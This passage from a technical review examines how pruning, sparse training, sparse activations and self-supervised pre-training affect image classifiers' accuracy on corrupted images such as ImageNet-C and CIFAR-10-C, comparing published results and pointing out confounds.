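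Yang and colleagues' comparison also includes 43.3% for *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks* (2023), which combines a relative of SAM with weight removal. That network had an improved recipe too, and its paper describes a test with 19 corruption types instead of the usual 15. The 39.8% for SAM matches Trinh and colleagues' result, but an otherwise similar table in *Suppress and Diversify* lists the same number for Saikia and colleagues' total variation method, so one of the two labels may be wrong.

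Trinh and colleagues trained each method three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points on ImageNet-C, so DAMP's 1.6-point lead over SAM is unlikely to be chance. Yang and colleagues report single figures without a spread, so the 0.6-point difference between freezing and returning the first layers could be chance.

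## Pruned and sparsely trained networks

A sparse network holds many of its weights at zero, which amounts to deleting connections. Engineers do this mainly to save memory and computation, and experiments have given conflicting results about its effect on performance on corrupted images. In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained with some weights at zero did slightly better than dense networks, which use all their weights. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that corruption harmed ImageNet networks substantially more when some of their weights had been removed, or pruned.

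Pruning starts from a dense network and removes weights, either after training or in stages during it, while sparse training never uses all the weights at once. Both methods produce sparse weights, so the same connections are missing for every image. In a network with sparse activations, each image activates only a few units, and different images activate different ones. A network can have either kind of sparsity without the other.

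### How deleting a weight can help or harm

Deleting a connection helps if the connection would have carried only disturbance, but hurts if it would have carried a spare copy of useful information. The locally connected digit network is an example of the first case, since most of its units had no link to the white border.

The two-feature classifier with 25 copies of feature B shows the harm. Suppose we delete some of the copies and enlarge the weights on the rest to keep B's total weight at 62.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 affects feature A and each copy independently.

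| Copies of B kept | Clean error (%) | Error under noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 24 |

A developer who checked only clean accuracy would see no cost at any level of pruning.

### The remove-and-regrow loop

Dynamic sparse training changes which connections exist while the network learns:

1. Choose a sparsity, such as 50%, and switch off that share of the connections at random.
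2. Train the remaining weights as usual for a fixed number of steps. Wu and colleagues used 500 steps for CIFAR and 2,000 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.
3. Remove the active weights closest to zero, at first a tenth of them in most of these experiments.
4. Switch on the same number of connections elsewhere.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

The oldest version, SET, picks the new connections at random. RigL picks those with the largest gradients. A missing connection still has a gradient, because the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the weight from input $x_i$ to unit $j$ is

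$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=x_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's total input. This need not be zero when the weight is. RigL has to compute it for every missing connection, but only when it updates the connections.

Two other versions reduce the number of weights towards a target during training. MEST starts slightly above the target. GraNet starts with most of the weights, 80% for CIFAR and 95% for ImageNet, and regrows fewer than it removes until it reaches the target.

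In theory, training ResNet-34 at 50% sparsity takes half the arithmetic of dense training. Wu and colleagues simulated sparsity by multiplying the missing weights by zero, so their experiments did not reduce the arithmetic.

### Results on corrupted images and videos

On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-34 trained with SET at 50% sparsity was more accurate than its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 corruption types. The average gains are small, however. Accuracies in the table are percentages averaged over corruption types and severities. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, and 3D ResNet-50 and I3D are video networks. UCF101 contains about 13,000 videos of 101 human actions.

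| Test data | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG-16 | 40% | 73.32 | 73.64 | 73.47 | 73.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65 | 52.56 | 52.56 | 51.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42 | 16.46 | 16.50 | 15.82 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38 | 38.70 | 38.64 | 38.72 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base | 10% | 54.68 | 54.73 | 55.15 | 54.94 |
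| Corrupted UCF101 | 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14 | 52.71 | 53.00 | 53.57 |
| Corrupted UCF101 | I3D | 10% | 53.58 | 55.00 | 56.30 | 55.21 |

The sparse networks do better than the dense ones in every comparison except one, where GraNet ties on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, sparse ResNet-50s gain only 0.26 to 0.34 points. Gains this small could be partly chance, given how much Trinh and colleagues' results on this benchmark varied between training runs. The agreement between RigL, MEST and GraNet is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are compared with the same dense result. If that dense network happened to be slightly worse than usual, all three would appear to gain.

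Wu and colleagues also report a gain of nearly 25% for MEST on ImageNet-C under Gaussian and impulse noise at severity 5. This is a relative gain,

$$\frac{a_{\text{sparse}}-a_{\text{dense}}}{a_{\text{dense}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy. In percentage points, it equals a quarter of the dense network's accuracy under the same noise. That is 1 point if the dense network gets 4% right and 2.5 points if it gets 10% right. Wu and colleagues don't list the dense accuracy, so an exact conversion isn't possible. A clean-trained network gets few answers right under the strongest noise, so the gain is probably much closer to 1 point than to 25. Over all corruption types and severities, MEST's gain was 0.26 points.

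They don't list clean accuracies for the CIFAR and ImageNet networks either, so the effective robustness of these networks is unknown. The nearest substitute is accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a set of new, uncorrupted photographs. On the version that most closely imitates the original test set, the dense ResNet-50 scored 64.6% and the sparse ones 64.1% to 64.6%. Higher clean accuracy therefore probably does not explain the sparse networks' gains on ImageNet-C.

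Wu and colleagues report both clean and corrupted results for one experiment, in which they trained networks to label every pixel in a photograph, starting from a pre-trained network. At 10% sparsity, the share of correctly labelled pixels stayed at 85.7% on clean images and rose from 76.8% to 77.4% on corrupted ones. But the overlap between predicted and true regions improved more on clean images (0.8 points) than on corrupted ones (0.5 points).

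### Less reliance on fine detail

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the sparse networks' lower reliance on high spatial frequencies. Their main evidence comes from filtering clean test images. The sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet when the highest frequencies were removed, and about equally accurate when the lowest were removed. On Tiny ImageNet, the advantage on images without the highest frequencies appeared early in training and grew.

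The filtering test shows that sparse networks depend less on fine detail. It does not measure how they respond to added high-frequency noise, which a Fourier heat map would measure. Yin and colleagues' experiment with a low-pass filter also showed that ignoring high frequencies gives only part of the protection that training on noise does.

The gains across corruption types give mixed support. On ImageNet-C, the sparse networks gained most under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which have a lot of high-frequency energy. On a second set of ten corruptions, designed to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, they also gained under brown and Perlin noise, which, as usually defined, are strongest at low frequencies.

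Wu and colleagues also mapped the zero weights and found that they cluster in particular input and output channels, especially in the deeper layers. The network therefore largely disconnects some of its features. A dense network has the same pattern, but with small weights instead of zeros. The maps don't establish that the disconnected features are the ones that detect fine detail.

### 38.7% against 39.2%

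Yang and colleagues list dynamic sparse training at 38.7% on ImageNet-C, half a point below their dense baseline of 39.2%. They probably copied the 38.7% from the earlier paper by Wu and colleagues, which reports the same figure to the nearest tenth. If so, the shortfall is not a failed replication, and the right comparison is with Wu and colleagues' own dense network, which dynamic sparse training beats by 0.3 points (38.7% against 38.4%).

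The two dense baselines differ by 0.8 points, more than twice the 0.3-point gain from sparsity, although both groups trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with the same batch size and initial learning rate. The conflict between the papers is therefore weak evidence against sparse training, but a gain this small also means little without repeated runs in one laboratory.

### Pruned networks that look intact on clean images

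The evidence that pruning does harm is stronger. Hooker and colleagues removed the smallest weights of ResNet-50 in stages during training on ImageNet. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, summarise the result as a fall of up to 40% in accuracy on corrupted images, while accuracy on clean images remained strong. Hooker and colleagues also found this pattern on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 uncorrupted photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, so the weakness is not limited to artificial corruption.

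Liebenwein and colleagues reported similar results in 2021 for a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C. According to Diffenderfer and colleagues, the pruned networks matched the original on clean images but were more fragile on shifted ones, even when training included data augmentation.

Two later studies using CIFAR-10-C found little harm from pruning. One of them, *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues, 2022), compared eight ways of pruning ResNet-18 before, during or after training. Most methods kept the dense network's accuracy on corrupted images, and at high sparsity, pruning during training did slightly better than pruning before it.

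Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned trained networks by up to 70% and then trained them for another 40 epochs. Removing individual weights or whole filters did not reduce accuracy on corrupted images. Removing channels reduced it in one of two networks, ResNet-164, when they pruned about 60% or more.

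Mitra and colleagues' pruning percentages are not all comparable. When they removed filters from ResNet-110, they pruned only the first layer of each block in the first third of the network. Pruning at a ratio of 70% therefore left most of the network untouched, and we can infer little from it about a network that has lost 70% of all its weights.

Ayle and colleagues also searched for a robust sparse network inside a trained dense one. They kept the weights fixed and used images with Gaussian noise to learn which half to delete. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 66.2% to 70.0%. When they instead chose the deletions to detect images from outside the training categories, accuracy fell to 64.5%. The gain therefore came from choosing the deletions with noisy images, not from sparsity alone.

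### Pruning in many rounds

Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that the choice of pruning method explains the harm. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10-C. The two conventional ones, pruning once after training and pruning gradually during it, made networks less robust than dense ones, especially at high sparsity.

Two others prune in rounds. In each round, they train the network fully, remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, and train again. Before retraining, weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training, while learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. The last two methods leave the weights at their random starting values and learn which ones to keep. One of them, edge-popup, can remove the same share of weights from every layer or choose which to remove across the whole network.

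The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 trained without augmentation for robustness.

| Network | Clean, 80% removed | Corrupted, 80% removed | Clean, 95% removed | Corrupted, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, for comparison | 95.1 | 73.7 | 95.1 | 73.7 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 | 74.4 | 95.1 | 74.3 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 | 75.7 | 95.7 | 75.6 |
| Edge-popup, same share of each layer | 93.7 | 76.7 | 94.0 | 73.1 |
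| Edge-popup, whole network | 94.4 | 74.4 | 92.7 | 73.4 |

At 80% sparsity, edge-popup with the same sparsity in every layer has the highest corrupted accuracy, even though its weights are random. Yang and colleagues likewise found that freezing the first layers at their random starting weights helped. Edge-popup's advantage is gone by 95% sparsity. Learning-rate rewinding improves both clean and corrupted accuracy at every sparsity shown.

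To find out which part of learning-rate rewinding matters, Diffenderfer and colleagues started with a simpler method and built up to the full procedure, at 95% sparsity. Pruning once and then fine-tuning for a long period gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning rate raised this to 72.6%. Spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%.

More rounds also mean more training. Reaching 95% sparsity takes 13 rounds, or about 2,080 epochs by the paper's formula, while the dense network was trained for 160. The paper does not include a dense network trained for 2,080 epochs with the same restarts, so some or all of the gain might come from the extra training. The comparison does show that a network can lose 95% of its weights and still match a normally trained dense one on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The rewinding methods used a slightly different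 ResNet-18 from the dense baseline, but the baseline had the better design, so this does not explain the gain.

In *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) also blame the pruning method rather than sparsity itself. The paper shares two authors with *A Winning Hand* and cites its results for this claim, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Results at 80 to 90% sparsity

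In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) tested gradual pruning with the same 220-epoch schedule for each method. They trained the dense networks and most of the pruned ones with ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation.

The methods differ mainly in the score that decides which weights to remove. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much the loss would rise if weight $w_i$ became zero. If $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, the estimate is $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$. Ueno and colleagues divide this by the size of the weight, which gives a score proportional to

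$$H_{ii}\,|w_i| .$$

They approximate $H_{ii}$ by a squared gradient. The new score ranks small weights higher than Optimal Brain Damage does when the loss is sensitive to them. For example, between a weight of 1 with $H_{ii}=1$ and a weight of 0.1 with $H_{ii}=20$, Optimal Brain Damage keeps the larger weight, while the new score keeps the smaller one.

The table gives accuracies in per cent at 90% sparsity. HAP is another method based on second derivatives, and AdaSAP is the method from *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*.

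| Pruning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 96.1 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 93.6 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 39.6 |
| HAP | 95.8 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 39.4 |
| AdaSAP | 89.6 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 31.3 |
| Ueno and colleagues | 96.1 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 43.2 |

Every pruned network is less accurate than the dense one on corrupted images. Clean accuracy understates this loss, as it did in the work of Hooker and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, HAP loses 0.4 points on clean images and 2.3 on corrupted ones. On ImageNet-100, even the best method loses 0.1 points on clean images and 1.4 on corrupted ones.

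These networks don't fit the frequency account either. Ueno and colleagues used Fourier heat maps on CIFAR-10 to compare each pruned network's error with the dense network's. HAP's error was, in relative terms, 10.5% higher at low frequencies and 3.5% higher at high ones. None of the four pruned networks had a lower average error than the dense network in either band. Any protection against high-frequency damage at 10 to 50% sparsity had therefore disappeared at 90%.

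### Adjusting the radius to the sparsity

Ueno and colleagues also changed the radius of the sharpness-aware step, the distance $\rho$ that it moves the weights. In a pruned network with sparsity $s$, only a fraction $1-s$ of the weights can move. Averaged over all the original weights, with the deleted ones counted as unmoved, the typical change shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{1-s}$. They compensate by setting

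$$\rho(s)=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-s}} .$$

At 90% sparsity, this raises the radius from 0.5 to 1.58.

The argument depends on including the deleted weights in the average. Plain sharpness-aware minimisation with a fixed radius already moves each surviving weight about 3.2 times as far as a weight in the dense network, because fewer weights share the same total distance. The adjusted radius moves each one 10 times as far. We could therefore see the method as simply using a larger radius in sparser networks. Ueno and colleagues did not compare it with a larger radius that stays fixed throughout training.

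Adjusting the radius has little effect on its own. Across four pruning scores and two sparsity levels, it changed accuracy on ImageNet-100-C by between −0.5 and +0.8 points. Seven of the eight changes were positive, but standard deviations between runs ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5 points. The choice of pruning score matters much more. At 90% sparsity with a fixed radius, the new score gave 42.9% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for HAP, and adjusting the radius added only 0.3 points.

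### Why the results differ

Sparsity level accounts for part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues removed 10 to 50% of the weights in most of their experiments and found small gains, while gradual pruning to 80 or 90% caused losses. But there is no fixed threshold, since in one of their tests a fully connected network trained with SET at 95% sparsity scored 25.6% on corrupted images of clothing, compared with 19.8% for the dense version. Both scores are low for a task with ten categories. Fully connected networks have many more connections than they need, as the digit networks did.

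How much of a network can be pruned also depends on the difficulty of the task. At 90% sparsity, Ueno and colleagues' method lost 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C but 2.2 on CIFAR-100-C with the same type of network. Diffenderfer and colleagues note that pruning in rounds harmed small networks more than large ones in Liebenwein and colleagues' experiments. Most of the reassuring results come from CIFAR-10, often with large networks, and may not hold on ImageNet.

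Sparsity can help much less when training also uses data augmentation. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100-C, SET's advantage over dense training was 0.9 points without Mixup and 0.2 points with it. In Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments, learning-rate rewinding at 95% sparsity improved ResNet-18 by 1.9 points without AugMix and 0.4 points with it. Edge-popup did better than the dense network without AugMix but worse with it. At 80% sparsity with AugMix, its two versions scored 87.8% and 88.4% on corrupted images, compared with 89.2% for the dense network.

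A wider network kept more of the benefit. With AugMix, a double-width ResNet-18 pruned by learning-rate rewinding reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 89.3% for the dense version. Combining six such networks, and choosing among them by the frequency content of the test images, raised accuracy to 92.75%.

The rest of the recipe can strongly affect how a method ranks. AdaSAP was the best of the earlier methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where it used an improved recipe, but it was the worst method in every test with Ueno and colleagues' recipe.

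### Sparse activations

All these experiments removed weights but did not limit how many units could be active for a given image. Ahmad and Scheinkman, in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, also made activations sparse. They kept only the $k$ largest outputs in a layer and set the others to zero. Diffenderfer and colleagues cite the paper as a successful example of robustness to white noise.

The idea depends on sparse patterns rarely overlapping by chance. A unit that recognises a pattern through connections to 20 of the pattern's active units, and responds if at least 10 of them are on, still responds after noise has switched off half of them. For an unrelated pattern, each of the 20 can be modelled as independently on, with a probability equal to the share of active units in the layer.

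| Share of units active | Chance of a false response |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 10% | 7 in a million |
| 2% | about 2 in a trillion |

When few units are active, a unit that recognises a pattern can still respond to a very noisy version of it without making many false responses. When half the units are active, false responses are rare only if the unit requires a nearly perfect match, and a little noise then stops it from responding.

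This calculation assumes that noise switches units off one at a time. A corrupted image can instead change which units have the $k$ largest inputs. Adding the same amount to every unit's input leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same units stay on. But when two units have nearly equal inputs, even slight noise can swap their order.

White noise on handwritten digits is also a narrow test, and the results for pruned weights on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C cannot replace a wider one. In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, networks did better on corrupted images when training discouraged units from specialising in one class. This gives some reason for caution, because a specialised unit is off for most images, although a layer can also have few active units without any of them specialising in a class.

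## Learning from images without labels

Self-supervised learning uses tasks whose answers come from the images themselves, so it needs no human labels. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) added such a task to supervised training by rotating each image and training the classifier to predict the angle. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. Other researchers pre-train networks on label-free tasks and then fine-tune them with labels. Some of these networks also do better on corrupted images than networks trained only with labels, but much of the advantage disappears when the supervised network gets an equally good training recipe.

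### Predicting the rotation

The network has two outputs, both computed from the features in its second-to-last layer. One gives a probability for each category, and the other gives a probability for each of four rotations: 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If $R_r(x)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $r$, the combined loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r}-\log q\big(r\mid R_r(x)\big),$$

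where $p$ is the category output, $q$ is the rotation output and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The second term doesn't use the label $y$.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a zebra to illustrate why this might help. Stripes may be enough to identify the animal, but they look much the same either way up. To tell whether the zebra is upside down, the network has to use the animal's shape. Noise and blur damage fine texture more than overall shape, so a network that has also learned shape can still use it when the texture is damaged. The researchers did not measure whether their network relied more on shape than an ordinary one.

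The gains varied widely across the 19 corruption types. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points under Gaussian noise, 11.4 under glass blur, 8.9 each under shot noise and reduced contrast, and 4.2 under frost. It fell slightly under JPEG compression.

Clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.5%, which means clean error fell by 15%, nearly as much as the 17% fall in corrupted error. Hendrycks and colleagues treat clean accuracy as essentially unchanged and conclude that it hides the benefit. If the trend line for these corruptions had a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the higher clean accuracy alone would predict 75.6% accuracy on corrupted images, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. Nobody measured the slope for this experiment, so the network's effective robustness is unknown.

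The rotation task ran alongside supervised training throughout, so this experiment tests regularisation rather than pre-training. The network also processed rotated copies of every image, while the ordinary network did not. The experiment did not include a network trained to give rotated images their usual labels, so it does not show whether predicting the angle matters.

### Other tasks alongside the labels

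Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, tested four extra tasks in the same way, with ten training runs for each. In the jigsaw task, the network identifies how the nine pieces of an image have changed places. In the context task, it predicts where one patch lies relative to another. In the geometric task, it identifies the transformations applied to an image, such as shearing or scaling. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

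| Extra task | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | MNIST, clean | MNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 66.2 | 98.9 | 77.6 |
| Rotation | 89.3 | 64.4 | 98.8 | 69.3 |
| Context | 72.2 | 58.1 | 99.0 | 71.8 |
| Geometric | 89.1 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 72.3 |
| Jigsaw | 90.1 | 71.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 |

In Bui and Maifeld-Carucci's experiment, the rotation task raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered corrupted accuracy, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues' result would suggest. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci used eight angles instead of four, gave both losses equal weight, and had a much weaker baseline (86.9% clean accuracy against 94.7%). Rotating a square image by 45 degrees also leaves empty corners unless they are filled in, so a network might recognise some angles from these corners without learning anything about shape.

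On handwritten digits, all four tasks reduced accuracy on corrupted images by 5 to 8 points and barely changed accuracy on clean ones. Rotation is poorly suited to digits because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The benefit of an extra task therefore depends on the task and the images.

### Contrastive learning and masked reconstruction

In true pre-training, a network first learns a task that needs no labels and is then trained on labelled data, as with the deep belief networks for handwritten digits. Most current work uses one of two kinds of label-free task.

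Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar representations, while giving different images dissimilar ones. SimCLR, the method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), alters images by cropping, flipping, colour distortion and blur. If $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of two copies of one image, the loss is

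$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers $z'$ and the copies of all other images in the batch. MoCo-v3 is a later contrastive method. DINO and BYOL don't compare different images. Instead, one network learns to match the output of a second, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first network's weights.

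Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part, much as denoising autoencoders do. The masked autoencoder in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) divides an image into 196 patches and hides a random 75% of them. An encoder processes the 49 visible patches, and a small decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. Developers then discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder on labelled images with nothing hidden.

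### Comparisons on the same images

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared ViT-B/16 vision transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. The networks pre-trained without labels were all then fine-tuned with labels. The test images came from an image generator, which added six weather-like conditions, such as snow, fog and dust, and eight changes of style, such as cartoon and painting. Style changes are a different kind of shift from corruption, so the averages below are only indirect evidence about corrupted photographs.

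Relative mCE again compares the accuracy a model loses on corrupted images with the accuracy AlexNet loses, and lower is better. DeiT and DeiT3 are supervised recipes with no label-free pre-training.

| Training | Accuracy without shift (%) | Accuracy at fourth of five severities (%) | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, standard ViT recipe | 87 | 77 | 92.6 |
| Supervised, DeiT | 90 | 83 | 74.6 |
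| Supervised, DeiT3 | 91 | 84 | 61.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 92 | 84 | 73.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 92 | 85 | 66.9 |
| DINO | 91 | 84 | 67.6 |

Dünkel and colleagues also give DINO's relative mCE as 63.6 elsewhere in the paper. They conclude that label-free pre-training makes networks more robust, and all three label-free networks are clearly more robust than the first supervised one. But DeiT3 has the lowest relative mCE, so changing the supervised recipe improved robustness more than any label-free method did. The last four networks are nearly equal in accuracy at the fourth severity, despite large differences in relative mCE.

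They also report that label-free pre-training helps more than supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset. The supervised network had a relative mCE of 72.2. DINO and MoCo-v3 did better, but the masked autoencoder did slightly worse.

*MultiMAE* (2022) compares similar networks on ImageNet-C itself, again after full fine-tuning. The last column is estimated by multiplying the mCE by AlexNet's average corrupted error of 78.9% and subtracting the result from 100%.

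| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Approximate corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 49.7 | 61 |
| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 | 64 |
| MoCo-v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 | 64 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.3 | 51.6 | 59 |

The masked autoencoder has the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest on corrupted ones. DINO and MoCo-v3 improve on the supervised network on both, but this advantage also depends on the baseline. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* reports an mCE of 45.8 for its own supervised network of the same size, which is as good as DINO and MoCo-v3. The two papers' measurements seem comparable, since both report almost the same mCE for the masked autoencoder (51.6 and 51.7).

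Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, describe a fine-tuned masked autoencoder as strongly robust. On ten ImageNet categories, its accuracy fell only from 89.8% under mild blur to 80.8% under the strongest blur, which mixed pixels within an 11-pixel window of a 224-pixel image. It was still 60.8% accurate when the researchers hid the 90% of patches that received the most attention, as one would expect from a network pre-trained with most of each image missing. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell faster under noise than under other corruptions. The researchers did not test a supervised network in the same way, so their results don't show how much of this robustness comes from masked pre-training.

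### Larger models

The masked autoencoder looks much better at larger sizes. The table combines ImageNet-C results from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* with those from Dünkel and colleagues, whose supervised networks are DeiT3. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Size (millions of weights) | ImageNet-C mCE, masked | ImageNet-C mCE, supervised | CNS-Bench relative mCE, masked | CNS-Bench relative mCE, supervised |
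|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (86) | 51.7 | 45.8 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Large (304) | 41.8 | 42.3 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Huge (632) | 33.8 | 41.3 | 54.2 | 58.3 |

On both tests, masked pre-training is worse than supervised training at the smallest network size, about equal at the middle size and better at the largest. The supervised networks gain much less from being larger. Erhan and colleagues found that the benefit of pre-training depended on size in a similar way in their experiments on clean digits.

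Comparing a huge pre-trained network with a small supervised one would therefore mix the effects of size and pre-training. Increasing size alone lowers the masked autoencoder's mCE by 17.9. Replacing supervised training with masked pre-training lowers mCE by 7.5 at the largest size but raises it by 5.9 at the smallest.

Larger models also do better at contrastive learning on clean images. With the features frozen, a SimCLR ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet, 6.8 points below its supervised counterpart. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, 1.8 points below its own.

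### Augmentation

SimCLR trains networks on images altered by colour distortion and blur, which resemble some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A fair comparison with a supervised network therefore requires training that network on the same altered images.

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) tested networks on twelve distortions. Most self-supervised networks were no more robust than supervised ones. SimCLR was the exception, with large improvements on uniform noise, low contrast and images with only high frequencies. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) added supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations and found that SimCLR's advantage came largely from the augmentations, not the contrastive loss.

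Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, explain why augmentation matters so much when there are no labels. They analyse linear networks that can keep only a few directions of variation in the data. Suppose that a direction has variance $v$ across the training images, and that augmentation adds variance $a$ to it. The two kinds of pre-training keep the directions with the highest scores:

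$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}},\qquad \text{matching two copies: }\frac{v}{v+a}.$$

For example, an object feature might have $v=1$ and a background feature $v=4$, with augmentation adding a variance of 0.1 to the object and 4 to the background. Reconstruction gives the object a score of 0.95 and the background 1.41, so a network that can keep only one feature keeps the background. Matching augmented copies gives the object 0.91 and the background 0.50, so the network keeps the object.

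Reconstruction favours large variations because leaving them out causes large errors in the reconstructed image. In this example, augmentation would have to add a variance of more than 13.6 to the background before reconstruction favoured the object, whereas matching copies needs only 0.4. Without augmentation, matching copies gives every direction a score of 1, so it does not favour the object.

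In the linear model, supervised training with enough labelled examples can learn to ignore a nuisance in the training images, whatever the augmentation. The two label-free methods can do this only if the augmentation disturbs the nuisance enough.

Van Assel and colleagues tested these predictions by corrupting both the training and test images, whereas other experiments train on clean images and corrupt only the test images. As corruption severity rose from 1 to 5 on ImageNet-100, the masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR lost much more accuracy than a supervised network with the same augmentations. Under some corruptions, such as fog and frost, SimCLR's accuracy could fall by half while the supervised network's changed little.

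Each training image had one fixed corruption, so both of SimCLR's altered copies shared it. The network may have used the fog pattern to match copies of the same image. Adding mild fog during augmentation makes that cue less reliable. When Van Assel and colleagues added fog to the augmentations for VICReg, another method that matches copies, accuracy under the most severe fog rose from 43.5% to 70.9%.

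### Labels and the spread of features

Labels during pre-training do not necessarily make a network less robust. *SupMAE* (2022) added a supervised task to masked pre-training, and its average score over ImageNet-C and three sets of unusual images was 1.8 points higher than the masked autoencoder's.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) suggests that the way supervised training groups features may matter more than the labels themselves. Supervised training pulls all images of a category towards the same representation, while contrastive learning keeps them more spread out. The paper tested this by adding a small reward for spreading out the features to supervised training on CIFAR-10. The reward was proportional to

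$$U=-\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2}\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two random images and $f$ gives their features, scaled to length 1. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.2%. When the experimenters darkened the images, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.5%, and when they shuffled the patches of each image, it rose from 39.7% to 44.3%. Penalising the spread instead lowered both. So a supervised network can gain some of this robustness without a label-free task, although shuffled patches are far from ordinary camera damage.

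The effect of longer training is harder to isolate, because label-free methods usually need many more passes through the images. The same paper lists two versions of SwAV, a method that groups similar images into clusters, trained with different settings. They reached 72.0% and 74.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, but lost similar shares of that accuracy under distortion, 33.9% and 34.5%. Van Assel and colleagues gave SimCLR and the supervised network the same augmentations and optimisation settings, but trained both on corrupted images. The results on ImageNet-C don't include a supervised network trained for as long as the label-free pre-training and fine-tuning combined.

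### After full fine-tuning

Any robustness gained from label-free pre-training can survive fine-tuning of all the weights. The networks compared on CNS-Bench and ImageNet-C were fully fine-tuned, and DINO and MoCo-v3 still did better than the weaker supervised baselines. In Dünkel and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning reduced DINO's relative mCE to 67.6, from 85.1 when only a linear classifier was trained on top of the frozen pre-trained weights. Accuracy at the fourth severity rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy without a shift rose only from 90% to 91%.

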